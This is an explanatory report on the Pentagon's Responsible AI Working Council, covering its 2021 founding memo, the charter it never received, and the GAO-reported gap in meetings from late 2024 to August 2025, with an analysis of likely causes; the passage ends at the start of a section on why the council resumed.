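# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council: its months without meetings and its missing charter

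## What is the Responsible AI Working Council, and who created it?

The Responsible AI Working Council is a US Department of Defense committee in which officials from across the department coordinate the safe and lawful use of artificial intelligence. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. The council also still had no charter, a signed document that would set its authority, membership, duties, reporting line and how often it meets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news article on the audit.

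The Department of Defense is made up of many organizations, which it calls components. The department's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), a directive on the office that now leads AI policy, lists them: the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the inspector general, the defense agencies and field activities, and every other organizational entity in the department. A combatant command, such as Cyber Command, runs operations in a region or a field. A defense agency, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, does a specialized job for the whole department.

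AI is spread across these components. GAO's audit report, *Artificial Intelligence*, cites officials of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, a name for both the officer and the office), who put the number of reported uses at 378 as of February 2026. One of the best known is Maven, a project that began in 2017 and automatically identifies objects in imagery and video. CDAO officials told auditors that their approach is federated, meaning the CDAO writes the guidance and the components carry it out. The people doing the work therefore need somewhere to share information and settle problems, which the council is supposed to provide.

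"Department of War" and "Department of Defense" are names for the same department, and both appear in documents from 2026. The Secretary's January 2026 AI strategy has "Department of War" in its title, while GAO's auditors kept using "Department of Defense."

GAO can recommend changes but cannot compel an agency to make them. It can, however, keep a public record of which recommendations remain open. In one earlier case, GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partially agreed and sent a plan in August 2024. By September 2025 it had provided nothing further, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

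### The principles behind the name

Responsible AI is the department's term for its approach to designing, building, fielding and using AI in line with its AI Ethical Principles. The department argues that this approach should make AI safer and also speed its adoption because, as GAO summarizes the reasoning, people hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that sent its recommendations to Secretary of Defense Mark Esper in October 2019. The board had spent 15 months consulting AI experts, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The department adopted five principles on 21 February 2020:

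- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how it came to be built, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
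- Governable: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can shut off a system that misbehaves.

The Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* says the department was the first military in the world to adopt such principles. The principles are broad, and the word "appropriate" does not specify how much human judgment a target recognition program needs, or who should check that a contractor's documentation is good enough to audit.

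In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, the department's second-ranking official, added six "foundational tenets" that mark out where the practical work lies:

- Governance: oversight and accountability, both inside each component and across the department.
- Warfighter trust: training for users, and a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
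- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from the start of a purchase onward.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI considerations in the formal statements of what a new system must do.
- Ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and work on international norms.
- Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who know the subject.

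### The memo of 26 May 2021

Hicks created the council in a three-page memo that also set out the tenets (Department of Defense, 2021). In *Pentagon No. 2 reaffirms artificial intelligence principles, establishes 'Responsible AI Working Council'*, Doubleday (2021) described the memo as the Biden administration carrying forward principles from the Trump years.

The CDAO did not yet exist when Hicks gave the lead to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a central office established in June 2018. The JAIC's director was to coordinate the work "through" the new council.

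The center already had a similar committee. It had launched a Responsible AI Subcommittee of about 50 people from all the major components in March 2020, and in January 2021 the center wrote that the group had been meeting monthly. Defense One's *DoD Outlines Tenets of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* recounts this history in its coverage of the memo. The department therefore had recent experience of holding regular meetings on the subject.

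For the council Hicks wanted representatives at grade O-6 or the civilian equivalent. An O-6 is a colonel, or a captain in the Navy, one step below the generals and admirals. The memo assigned seats to a long list of offices:

- the military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force), the Joint Staff and US Special Operations Command;
- the offices of six under secretaries, covering acquisition and sustainment, the budget (the comptroller), intelligence and security, policy, personnel and readiness, and research and engineering;
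- the General Counsel, the Inspector General, and the division for privacy, civil liberties and transparency;
- the directors of operational testing and of cost assessment;
- the offices of the Chief Data Officer and the Chief Information Officer.

Lawyers, testers, buyers and budget staff would sit with the military users of AI, which makes sense because the tenets range from contract language to battlefield monitoring. The operational side had less representation. Special Operations Command was the only combatant command on the list, and no defense agency had a guaranteed seat. Other components could join with the JAIC's approval, including Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which GAO later surveyed about their use of AI.

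Hicks set four tasks. The memo mostly counts deadlines in days from signature, so the table gives the calendar dates as well.

| Task | What Hicks ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Council and training | Offices name their representatives in writing, and the JAIC trains them | 14 days for the names (9 June 2021); training within 30 days after that |
| Strategy and Implementation Pathway | The council drafts practical actions under the six tenets, with timelines and, where applicable, metrics | 90 days for a first version (24 August 2021); 150 days for the final one (23 October 2021) |
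| Workforce | The council identifies the skills needed and drafts a plan for building a group of experts and a literate wider workforce | Presentation by 1 October 2021 |
| Acquisition | The council recommends how to bring Responsible AI into purchasing requirements and supply chain risk management | Report in 120 days (23 September 2021) |

The second task produced the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), the document that matters most to the council's later history. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) called the 47-page plan "long-awaited" when the department released it on 22 June 2022, eight months after the date Hicks had set for the final version.

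The memo had the council draft, advise and coordinate, but gave it no power to inspect, approve or stop an AI system. A component that disliked the council's advice could ignore it unless someone with more authority intervened. The council's value depended on its members meeting, learning from each other and taking what they learned back to their offices.

Hicks did not specify how often the council should meet or name a chair, although the JAIC director was evidently meant to run the meetings. She called the council "an initial RAI [Responsible AI] working body" and left its "future role" to be defined in the Pathway, which the council itself was to write. Every task with a deadline was due by the end of October 2021.

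Hicks was starting the council quickly and may simply have left the meeting schedule to a later document. The Pathway did call for a charter, but until someone signed one, the council could stop meeting without breaking any schedule. By 2026 the council's standing had changed in one respect. Bot Mutiny, following GAO, describes it as the "permanent" working-level group for Responsible AI, but it still had no written rule on how often to meet.

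### A new office takes over

A new office replaced the JAIC within the council's first year. On 8 December 2021 Hicks announced the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, effective 1 February 2022, to bring scattered work on data, software and AI under one senior official. The new office supervised the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and worked with the department's Chief Data Officer.

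On the day the office opened, Hicks signed a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), which gave the CDAO the existing authorities of the organizations it absorbed. Neither memo mentions the council. The CDAO presumably inherited the council with the JAIC's other responsibilities, while the council was still working on the overdue Pathway.

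The CDAO later received its own formal charter, the directive of 18 November 2024 that also contains the list of components. The directive lists 41 lettered duties for the officer. One is to lead policy on AI assurance, including "responsible AI practices". Another is to set up and chair a "CDAO Council", which oversees data governance and resolves issues over the adoption of AI. Despite the similar name, that council is separate from the Responsible AI Working Council, which the duties do not mention.

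The directive canceled several older memos, including the ones that founded the JAIC and the CDAO. Hicks's memo of May 2021 is not on the list of cancellations, so the council kept its legal basis. The council continued to exist formally through the months when it did not meet. The CDAO was still responsible for running it when the department moved that office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025.

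### How the gap came to light

The audit began when the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. The committee made the request in Senate Report 118-188, which explains its version of the annual defense authorization bill, S. 4638. It sent the bill and the report to the full Senate on 8 July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

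The senators made their request before the council stopped meeting, so the missed meetings cannot have prompted it. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. The council stopped meeting within a few months after the audit began and resumed more than a year before it ended.

GAO relied on officials' statements to establish the gap in meetings. Bot Mutiny quotes the audit report as saying that CDAO officials "acknowledged that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025." This is fairly good evidence that the lapse happened, since the officials were admitting to a failure of their own office and had little to gain by inventing one. Officials from four components also told the auditors about Responsible AI problems during those months that would have benefited from collaboration, which fits the CDAO's account.

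The evidence is weaker on the details. If "late 2024" means some point between October and December, the council went without meeting for roughly eight to ten months. The number of missed meetings is harder to work out because the 2021 memo set no schedule. CDAO officials are also the source for the statement that the council resumed work in August 2025.

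## What was the council told to do in 2022, and what became of its charter?

The council's instructions since 2022 come mainly from one paragraph on page 15 of the Pathway, which the council drafted and Deputy Secretary Hicks signed. In that paragraph the Department of Defense (2022) turned the council from an "initial working body" into "a permanent working group" under a more senior committee. The paragraph then lists three things the council should do:

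- update its membership to reflect the Responsible AI leads, the officials whom member organizations were to put in charge of carrying out the Pathway;
- "formalize its role through a charter" that the CDAO would approve;
- help the CDAO report on progress across the department.

Bot Mutiny reports that the council still had no charter when GAO published its audit, almost four years and four months after the Pathway's release in June 2022.

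The change in membership also mattered because a council of Responsible AI leads would consist of people whose assigned job was the Pathway and who had to answer for the work they discussed. Under the 2021 memo, offices sent colonels or their civilian equivalents, for whom Responsible AI might be one duty among many.

### How a problem was supposed to reach the top

The same paragraph lays out a reporting chain with four levels:

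1. A Responsible AI lead carries out the Pathway in one component and keeps track of progress and obstacles there.
2. The lead reports both to the council, where the other leads can compare their own experience.
3. The council reports to the CDAO's governing council, a "4-star level" body that oversees data, analytics and AI for the whole department. Four stars is normally the highest rank a general or admiral holds in peacetime.
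4. The governing council takes a matter to the Deputy Secretary "when necessary."

The Navy's lead might find that a ship's computers cannot store the records an auditor would need to reconstruct what an AI system did. If the Army has already solved this problem, the two leads can settle it at a council meeting. If the solution needs money from several budgets, it probably has to go to the governing council, whose members are senior enough to commit their organizations. A dispute that two services could not resolve would go to the Deputy Secretary, who can give orders to both.

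The governing council is almost certainly the body now called the CDAO Council, since the descriptions match. CDAO's *Organization*, a history page on the office's website, dates its creation to 2022–2023, so the governing council existed within about 18 months of the Pathway. The Department of Defense directive of November 2024 also gave it a firm written basis, while the working-level council beneath it had only the 2021 memo and the paragraph on page 15.

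### Central policy and local execution

The Pathway follows the federated approach that CDAO officials described to GAO, leaving each component to find the people and resources for its assigned tasks. This approach is reasonable because the components own the systems, control the budgets and know how their forces use AI. A single office in Washington could hardly supervise every project, from logistics programs to targeting aids.

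Under this arrangement, however, the CDAO relies on the components to report whether its guidance works, and a component that has found a good solution has no particular reason to tell the others. The Pathway acknowledged the difficulty, noting that many of the tasks were "complex, cross-cutting" and would need input from across the department.

A forum is one way to get that input, but the Pathway also directed the CDAO to maintain a central repository of exemplary AI uses and to build "communities of interest or practice" for people working on Responsible AI. A repository is useful for sharing lessons that someone has already written up. It is less useful when two components disagree over what a policy means, or when a lead has a partial solution and wants to know whether anyone has the rest. Leads need to talk to each other in those cases, and the council was the place in the reporting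 chain for them to do so.

### The 64 lines of effort

The Pathway divides the work into 64 lines of effort and makes an office or group of offices responsible for each. Their numbers follow the six tenets in Hicks's 2021 memo, so line 1.2.3 is the third task in the second group under the first tenet, governance.

| Tenet | Lines of effort | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | Staff the CDAO's Responsible AI office; give users and developers a way to report concerns |
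| Warfighter trust | 10 | Build a testing framework; require vendors to supply training and manuals before a system enters use |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | 9 | Write standard contract language; publish guidance on privacy and unintended bias |
| Requirements validation | 4 | Collect AI requirements that programs can reuse |
| Ecosystem | 12 | Coordinate with intelligence agencies; hold an international workshop on AI ethics and safety |
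| Workforce | 13 | Create career paths for AI specialists; develop a common curriculum |

Some of these tasks call for a single document or event, while others are ongoing. The Joint Staff had to draft one memorandum on changes to the process for setting requirements (line 4.1.1), whereas the research office had to "continue research into emerging AI topics" (line 2.1.6). For several tasks, an office only has to "explore" whether something is needed, such as a procedure for checking new weapons and other warfighting systems against the AI Ethical Principles (line 1.4.1). A count of finished lines is therefore a rough measure of how much Responsible AI work the department has done.

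The CDAO has a part in more than 40 of the lines, and the Responsible AI leads in more than 20. Five lines show how much the plan relied on the leads and on the council that was supposed to bring them together.

Line 1.1.2 required the council's member organizations to designate or hire the leads. It is the only one of the 64 lines that mentions the council by name. CDAO officials told GAO that it was among the first lines the department completed. The line also called for each lead to have "adequate authorities, staffing, and resources," which is much harder to verify than whether a lead has been named.

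**Line 1.2.1** requires the leads to report exemplary uses of AI to the CDAO at least once a year. The reports should cover best practices, how systems failed, ways to reduce risk, and any concerns users or developers raised. The failures are probably the most valuable part, because another component may be about to buy or build a similar system.

**Line 1.2.3** gave the leads until about December 2022, six months after the Pathway's approval, to tell the CDAO about significant barriers to meeting Responsible AI requirements. These could include missing hardware or software for tracing, auditing and investigating what a system had done. The leads were to update their reports every year.

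Line 3.2.2 splits the decision about when to use the Responsible AI tools between the CDAO and the components. The CDAO writes guidance based on the technology's maturity, the project's sensitivity and the overall risk, and the leads assess those factors for their own systems. Two leads could grade nearly identical systems differently, and the system with the lower grade would get less scrutiny. The leads would be more likely to notice the discrepancy if they met.

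**Line 5.1.3** calls for the CDAO, the leads and the department's privacy and civil liberties office to coordinate "regularly" with government bodies outside the department, such as the Office of Management and Budget, but does not define "regularly."

Lines 1.2.1 and 1.2.3 require the leads to report to the CDAO, while page 15 requires them to report progress and barriers to the council. These requirements overlap, but a lead could satisfy both lines by sending the CDAO a document once a year. The department could therefore mark these lines complete even if the leads never met to discuss the reports.

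### An instruction outside the task list

The charter instruction was weaker than those around it. The Pathway says that the council "will be" permanent and "directs" member organizations to name leads, but it says that the council "should" formalize its role through a charter. It sets no deadline for the charter and leaves it out of the 64 lines of effort, so the charter had no number and no responsible office in the list that officials would use to follow the work.

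Two lines come close to requiring a charter. Under line 1.1.7, the CDAO was to update the department's "existing governance framework" for developing and delivering AI, and under line 5.1.1 it was to find gaps in participation in the governance bodies it led. A careful official might have written a charter as part of either task, but the CDAO could have completed both without one.

Because the charter was not a separate line of effort (LOE), the department could have completed all 64 lines without giving the council a charter. Line 1.1.3 called for measures of Responsible AI adoption, including "progress on individual LOEs." Those measures would show whether the components had named their leads, but not whether the council had a charter. According to Bot Mutiny, CDAO documentation listed 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete in April 2026, but the missing charter could not have appeared on that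 list as a separate item.

This shows how officials could have overlooked the charter, but it does not establish that they did. The council itself wrote the document that contains the instruction, and the wording is plain. The council's members, or the CDAO officials who would have had to approve a charter, may have remembered the instruction and decided that other work came first.

### The council's record to late 2024

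There is little public evidence of what the council did after finishing the Pathway. The main account comes from Diane Staheli, who became the CDAO's chief of Responsible AI shortly before the Pathway came out. In *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), an interview the CDAO published that December, she called the council "instrumental in shaping our current direction." She said it would be "a key governance element for the Department" that would identify "bright spots" and "pain points" and help set the future direction.

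Staheli also said that, with the Pathway's adoption, "we have formalized the governance construct." The Pathway used the same verb about the council's charter, but GAO's later finding shows that the council had no charter at that point. Staheli more likely meant that the signed Pathway was itself the formal step. If colleagues in the CDAO agreed, a separate charter may have seemed to them like mere paperwork.

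The interview is an office's public account of its own work, and it is more about plans than results. Staheli expected to spend the following year building tools, developing a curriculum and gathering data on whether the Pathway was having an effect. At least one of the planned products appeared, a Responsible AI Toolkit that guides project teams through a voluntary check of their work against the AI Ethical Principles. The CDAO developed the toolkit, but it is unclear how much the council contributed.

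If the gap in meetings began in late 2024, as GAO's account indicates, the council had presumably been meeting until then. Staheli's account does not cover how often it met, who attended or what it decided. Neither the interview nor the CDAO's 2024 directive mentions a draft charter, though one may exist inside the department.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

The CDAO's own charter was also late. In its memo of 1 February 2022, the Department of Defense told the new office to review the governance structures for data, analytics and AI and offer recommendations by 1 May. A chartering directive setting out the CDAO's responsibilities and authority was to be ready for Hicks's approval by 1 June. That directive was three weeks overdue when the department released the Pathway, which linked the council's permanent status to "the chartering of the CDAO and its governing processes." Officials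 may have wanted to settle the CDAO's charter before writing one for a working group beneath it.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024), published on 14 November 2024, found that the directive chartering the council was still a draft in June 2024, two years after it was due. The evaluators interviewed officials from four offices and reviewed drafts and correspondence. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff in the administrative office that publishes such policies.

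The delay had practical effects. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure," and each worried that their responsibilities overlapped. More than 60 authoritative documents still assigned responsibilities to the organizations that the CDAO had absorbed, and the new drafts dealt with only six of them. One administrative official told the evaluators that once the directive came out, "everyone will understand the rules of the road." The evaluation is fair evidence that a missing charter can cause confusion in this department, at least for a large office with budgets and rivals, though a working group that only advises has less to fight over.

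The evaluators had criticized the CDAO for lacking an approved plan to carry out its 2023 strategy on data and AI. John Turner, the acting deputy for policy, replied in September 2024 that the office had written guidance, and argued that the guidance needed no formal coordination or signature of its own because the strategy above it was already signed. Turner was not writing about the council, but the same reasoning would make its charter seem unnecessary, since Hicks had signed the Pathway. However, the page 15 paragraph has no meeting schedule, so Hicks's signature could not have set one.

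The evaluators found a documented schedule for another working group, the CDAO's Strategy and Implementation Working Group, which measures progress on the 2023 strategy. It met on 28 March and 16 May 2024, with people from 44 defense organizations attending, and was to report to the CDAO Council at the end of the fiscal year and annually after that. So in the months before the Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting, the CDAO was able to convene much of the department and keep records of the meetings.

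An outside review of AI governance by the DoD Inspector General, done close to the time when the council stopped meeting, mentions the Pathway and the toolkit but not the Responsible AI Working Council, its meetings or a charter for it. This omission shows little, because the evaluation covered the CDAO's strategy and policy documents, and the evaluators had no particular reason to ask about every group the office ran.

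The department issued the CDAO's directive on 18 November 2024, four days after the evaluation came out and 29 months after the Pathway. In the trade press, *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy* (Maher, 2024) called it "long-awaited." Waiting for the directive is a reasonable explanation for why the council had no charter until then, but GAO reported almost 23 months later that the council still did not have one.

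## Why did the council stop meeting from late 2024 to August 2025?

CDAO officials told GAO that other priorities had kept the council from meeting. Bot Mutiny names one, a toolkit for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) lists both the toolkit and "a government-wide AI risk-management effort."

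Both outlets introduce these examples with the word "including," so the officials may have given GAO other reasons. Bot Mutiny attributes the explanation to the officials, whereas EconoTimes writes that GAO linked the lapse to the competing work. The difference matters because officials explaining their own lapse have a motive to mention useful work they were doing instead, while auditors could have checked that account against staff records. Neither outlet reports such a check, so it is safest to treat both reasons as the officials' own.

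### How long the gap lasted

Based on the officials' dates, the council went between seven months (the end of December to the beginning of August) and eleven months (the beginning of October to the end of August) without meeting. The department does not appear to have published minutes of the council's meetings, so outsiders cannot use them to narrow this range.

Officials may have kept postponing the council's next meeting rather than formally suspending the council. A formal suspension would have had a date that officials could have given the auditors, but GAO gives only "late 2024." This is a guess, since GAO may have rounded an exact date.

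The admission also covers only meetings. Members may have kept emailing each other or talking one-on-one, and the CDAO's staff may have consulted some of them about particular projects.

### The generative AI toolkit

The toolkit is the "GenAI Toolkit" for people who lead generative AI projects. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), a news release of 11 December 2024, announced its public launch. The GenAI Toolkit is a version of the Responsible AI Toolkit that CDAO released in November 2023, and has the same structure and much of the same content.

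A project leader works through it in order, from the first idea for a system to its use. The CDAO rewrote some of the original questions, wrote new ones and added 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. One addition, a prescreening guide, helps users decide whether generative AI suits their need. For instance, a supply office that wants exact totals from a database might find that an ordinary search would be more reliable than a chatbot.

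The toolkit put into practice an earlier CDAO memo, "Guidelines and Guardrails," which advised components on how to find and handle the risks of generative AI. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division wrote the department's guidance on generative AI, according to CDAO's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* (2025), the official biography of the division's chief. Johnson was "Chief Architect" of the original toolkit, and his team developed the generative AI version.

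Given the launch date, work on the toolkit better explains why the gap began than why it lasted so long. If the council last met in early October 2024, Johnson's team may well have dropped the next meetings to finish the toolkit by December. But the council did not resume until more than seven months after the launch. And if it last met in late December, the toolkit was already public when the meetings stopped.

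Some work remained, since CDAO had promised regular updates and planned to add the new contents to the interactive web version of the original toolkit. But updating a toolkit is usually less work than building one, so it should have left time for occasional meetings.

The office had built a toolkit before without any reported gap in council meetings. It released the original in November 2023, and the officials dated the lapse only from late 2024. The comparison is rough because there is little evidence of how often the council met in 2023. Still, a second toolkit that reused much of the first should have been easier to build while holding meetings, unless the team had shrunk or had more to do.

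### The government-wide effort

The team had more to do by then. Neither outlet names the government-wide effort, so this is an inference, but the best match is a risk management working group under the Chief AI Officers Council. That council is made up of federal agencies' chief AI officers and is separate from both of the Pentagon's councils. The Federal Chief Information Officer chairs it, and its purposes include sharing templates and technical resources among agencies, according to its page on a government website, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council*.

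In late 2024 the working group was helping agencies comply with M-24-10, a March 2024 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo directed agencies to make progress with AI while managing its risks. It included minimum risk management practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

According to CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), the CDAO co-chaired the group, which was producing a version of the department's Responsible AI Toolkit to help other federal agencies meet the minimum practices in M-24-10 and in a national security memorandum on AI that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. The statement is undated, but it mentions Biden's memorandum as recent and the generative AI toolkit as "forthcoming," so the CDAO must have written it between late October and 11 December. The group was therefore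 at work around the time the council stopped meeting.

Martin Stanley, a researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, described its work with the group in GovCIO Media & Research's *Responsible AI Development Requires Risk Management*. NIST and the group were adapting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to measuring and reducing the risks of AI, for federal agencies and identifying resources and tools for those agencies to use.

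This group fits EconoTimes' description closely because it was government-wide, dealt with AI risk management and took up the time of the people responsible for the council. Two other projects from the same weeks could also fit:

- **The national security memorandum.** John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, told DefenseScoop (2024) in late October that the CDAO and the Pentagon's policy office were jointly leading the department's response. He had co-led a meeting on it that morning.
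- **Medical devices.** CDAO also mentioned an interagency effort to bring devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved into compliance with M-24-10.

GAO's phrase may also cover several of these at once. Whichever it covers, the basic explanation is still that the office was doing AI risk work for or with other agencies while its own council did not meet.

### Could the council have helped with the work?

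Both projects overlapped with tasks the Pathway had already given the Responsible AI leads. The leads were to help decide when projects should use the Responsible AI tools (line 3.2.2) and to join the CDAO in coordinating with outside bodies such as OMB (line 5.1.3). The CDAO could therefore have put both projects on the council's agenda instead of treating them as competition for its time.

The toolkit would have been a particularly good topic for a meeting because the CDAO intended it for the components to use. Leads from the Army or the Navy could have tried a draft on their own projects and reported which questions made no sense to a program office or would be interpreted differently by two services. Such problems are easier to fix before a launch, and the CDAO would have needed the leads' help afterward to persuade people to use a voluntary tool.

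The council had less to contribute to the interagency work. Officers who know how the Marine Corps buys software have no special knowledge of how a civilian agency should assess a benefits program. But the group was adapting the Pentagon's own toolkit, and the people who had used it were in the components. The CDAO was also holding what its statement calls "sustained dialogue across DoD" about applying M-24-10's practices to the department's AI. The statement does not mention the council as part of that dialogue, although the subject matched the council's job.

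The CDAO's choice is much easier to defend for the few weeks before the toolkit's December launch than for the spring and summer of 2025. The 2021 memo had given seats to around 20 offices, and consulting them takes time because someone has to write the agenda, send out drafts and deal with comments that may contradict each other. A small team facing a deadline could reasonably decide to publish first and ask for reactions later. But by the spring of 2025 the toolkit was already public, and the leads could have discussed how it was working.

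### One small team

The best evidence for the officials' explanation is that the same few people were responsible for all of this work. Besides running the division and designing the toolkits, Johnson co-chaired the interagency working group. According to his biography, he also represented the US on NATO's Data and AI Review Board, where he co-chaired another group on assessments, toolkits and standards. He or his immediate staff probably prepared the council's meetings too, and if so, a busy autumn could easily have left them no time to do it.

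The size of the team during the gap is uncertain. The division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That figure dates from at least five months after the council resumed meeting, so it doesn't establish how many people were available in late 2024, but it makes a staff shortage during the gap more plausible.

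Other parts of the government were also waiting for the CDAO to meet its other commitments. The White House expected agencies to follow M-24-10, and the office had given itself until 10 January to verify the department's path to compliance. The DoD Office of Inspector General had concluded in November 2024 that the office needed to act on its AI strategy and policy. The council had no comparable deadline or required meeting schedule, so its next meeting was the easiest commitment to postpone.

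The extra work was probably the immediate cause. The lack of a schedule cannot explain the timing, because the council had lacked one since 2021 and had apparently kept meeting for years. But it probably meant that nobody had to reschedule a missed meeting or explain why it had not taken place.

However, lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CDAO held other meetings. In its late 2024 statement, CDAO listed "regularly convening the CDAO Council" among the steps it had taken to comply with M-24-10. It also held a three-day Responsible AI in Defense Forum on 28–30 October 2024. The forum included the first in-person meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, which brings the department together with allies and partners, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024).

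The office thus managed to organize a large event on Responsible AI around the time its own council stopped meeting. The forum may even have contributed to the lapse, since the same team probably helped prepare it. A choice about priorities fits this evidence better than a simple lack of capacity. Canceling the governing council, which had senior members, or the forum, which had foreign guests, would have been embarrassing, but few people outside the department would have noticed if a group of colonels and civilian staff did not meet.

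### What else happened during the gap

The gap in meetings overlapped with a change of president, a rewrite of federal AI policy and a loss of senior staff at the CDAO, but neither outlet reports that CDAO officials blamed politics or departures for it. The dates below come mainly from GAO's September 2025 review of federal AI requirements, CDAO announcements and DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, published around May 2025.

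| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | President Biden issues the national security memorandum on AI |
| 11 December 2024 | The CDAO launches the generative AI toolkit |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan and a revision of OMB's AI memos |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB replaces its two AI memos |
| April 2025 | Douglas Matty takes over as CDAO |
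| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 14 August 2025 | The department moves the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| August 2025 | The council resumes; the CDAO's deputy, Margie Palmieri, is due to leave |

If the officials are right that the council last met in 2024, the new administration cannot have started the gap, because Trump took office on 20 January 2025. At most, the November election may have made officials reluctant to begin anything their successors might cancel. There is no direct evidence of that, and the CDAO was still launching products in December.

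The change of administration more plausibly explains why the gap lasted so long. On the first day of his new term, Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order, which contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies. Three days later, he issued an order calling for changes to M-24-10, which was awkward for the government-wide group because it had been writing material to help agencies comply with that memo. The uncertainty lasted ten weeks, until OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21.

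This could count either for or against the officials' explanation. Johnson's team should have had more time for the council in early 2025 if the group paused to wait for the new memo, but less if the group had to revise its drafts as the rules changed. The work did continue in some form. National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a later biography that uses the name "Department of War," describes him as chair of an AI Assurance Working Group under the same interagency council, tasked with helping agencies comply with federal AI risk requirements. This may be the old group under a new name, although the biography does not connect the two.

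The new policy also kept much of the structure for this work. OMB still required each agency to have a chief AI officer and planned to continue chairing an interagency council. GAO notes that M-25-21 required agencies to establish policies on generative AI, for which the Pentagon already had guidance and a toolkit.

Rescinding Biden's order did not abolish the department's Responsible AI program. The ethical principles dated from Trump's first term, and the council's authority came from Hicks's 2021 memo. GAO still cited the Pathway as department guidance in 2026. CDAO staff therefore had no clear legal reason to stop the meetings, although some may have wondered whether the new leadership would support a program closely associated with the Biden years.

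### Departures from the CDAO

The CDAO had three leaders during the gap. Radha Plumb led it until January 2025, Palmieri then served as acting head, and Matty took over in April. An acting head can keep routine work going but has less reason to revive a lapsed committee shortly before a new chief arrives, and the new chief may take months to learn that the committee exists.

Many other people left in the same period. DefenseScoop spoke to current and former officials who described an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff. Those who had left included:

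- Garrett Berntsen, deputy for mission analytics;
- Bonnie Evangelista, acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance;
- Jock Padgett, deputy for advanced command and control;
- Matt Strohmeyer, who led a series of experiments in sharing data between commands;
- Jennifer Hay, director of the Defense Digital Service, along with Hay's team.

Some CDAO staff left through programs that encouraged civilian employees to resign, and others found new jobs. One official said the organization was "clearly in crisis." The officials spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances against the new leadership, but the departures of named staff support their account. A defense official responded that the CDAO "continues to execute its mission" and that many of the personnel changes matched people to the office's needs.

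The reorganization also eliminated the CDAO chief technology officer's organization, which "no longer exists or manages resources," according to fiscal year 2026 budget documents that DefenseScoop later reported on. Officials were also considering merging the CDAO with other parts of the department, so staff who wanted to restart the council could not be sure which office would be running it a few months later.

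Evangelista's departure is probably the most relevant to the council, since the CDAO's directive treats responsible AI practices as part of AI assurance. Johnson was not among the departures DefenseScoop listed, and both biographies give his title as chief of Responsible AI. The program therefore seems to have kept its leader throughout the gap, which makes departures from the top of the CDAO a weaker explanation. Losses among Johnson's own staff would matter more, but DefenseScoop did not break down the departures by division.

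The departures also came too late to explain why the lapse began, because the resignation programs date from 2025, after the council had stopped meeting. The programs could have made it harder for the council to restart, as could the changes in leadership. An explanation that mentioned only the toolkit and the interagency work would omit much of what was happening in the officials' office by the spring. But officials did discuss staffing in general with GAO, and told the auditors that the Responsible AI Division was unlikely to fill its vacancies.

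### Why the council resumed in August 2025

Officials' reported explanations for the pause don't cover why the council started meeting again. No announcement from summer 2025 shows that Johnson's team had finished its work on the toolkit or with other agencies. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography suggests instead that the team's duties grew, since it credits the division with testing the most advanced AI models for weaknesses and mentions the toolkit's role in the White House's AI Action Plan.

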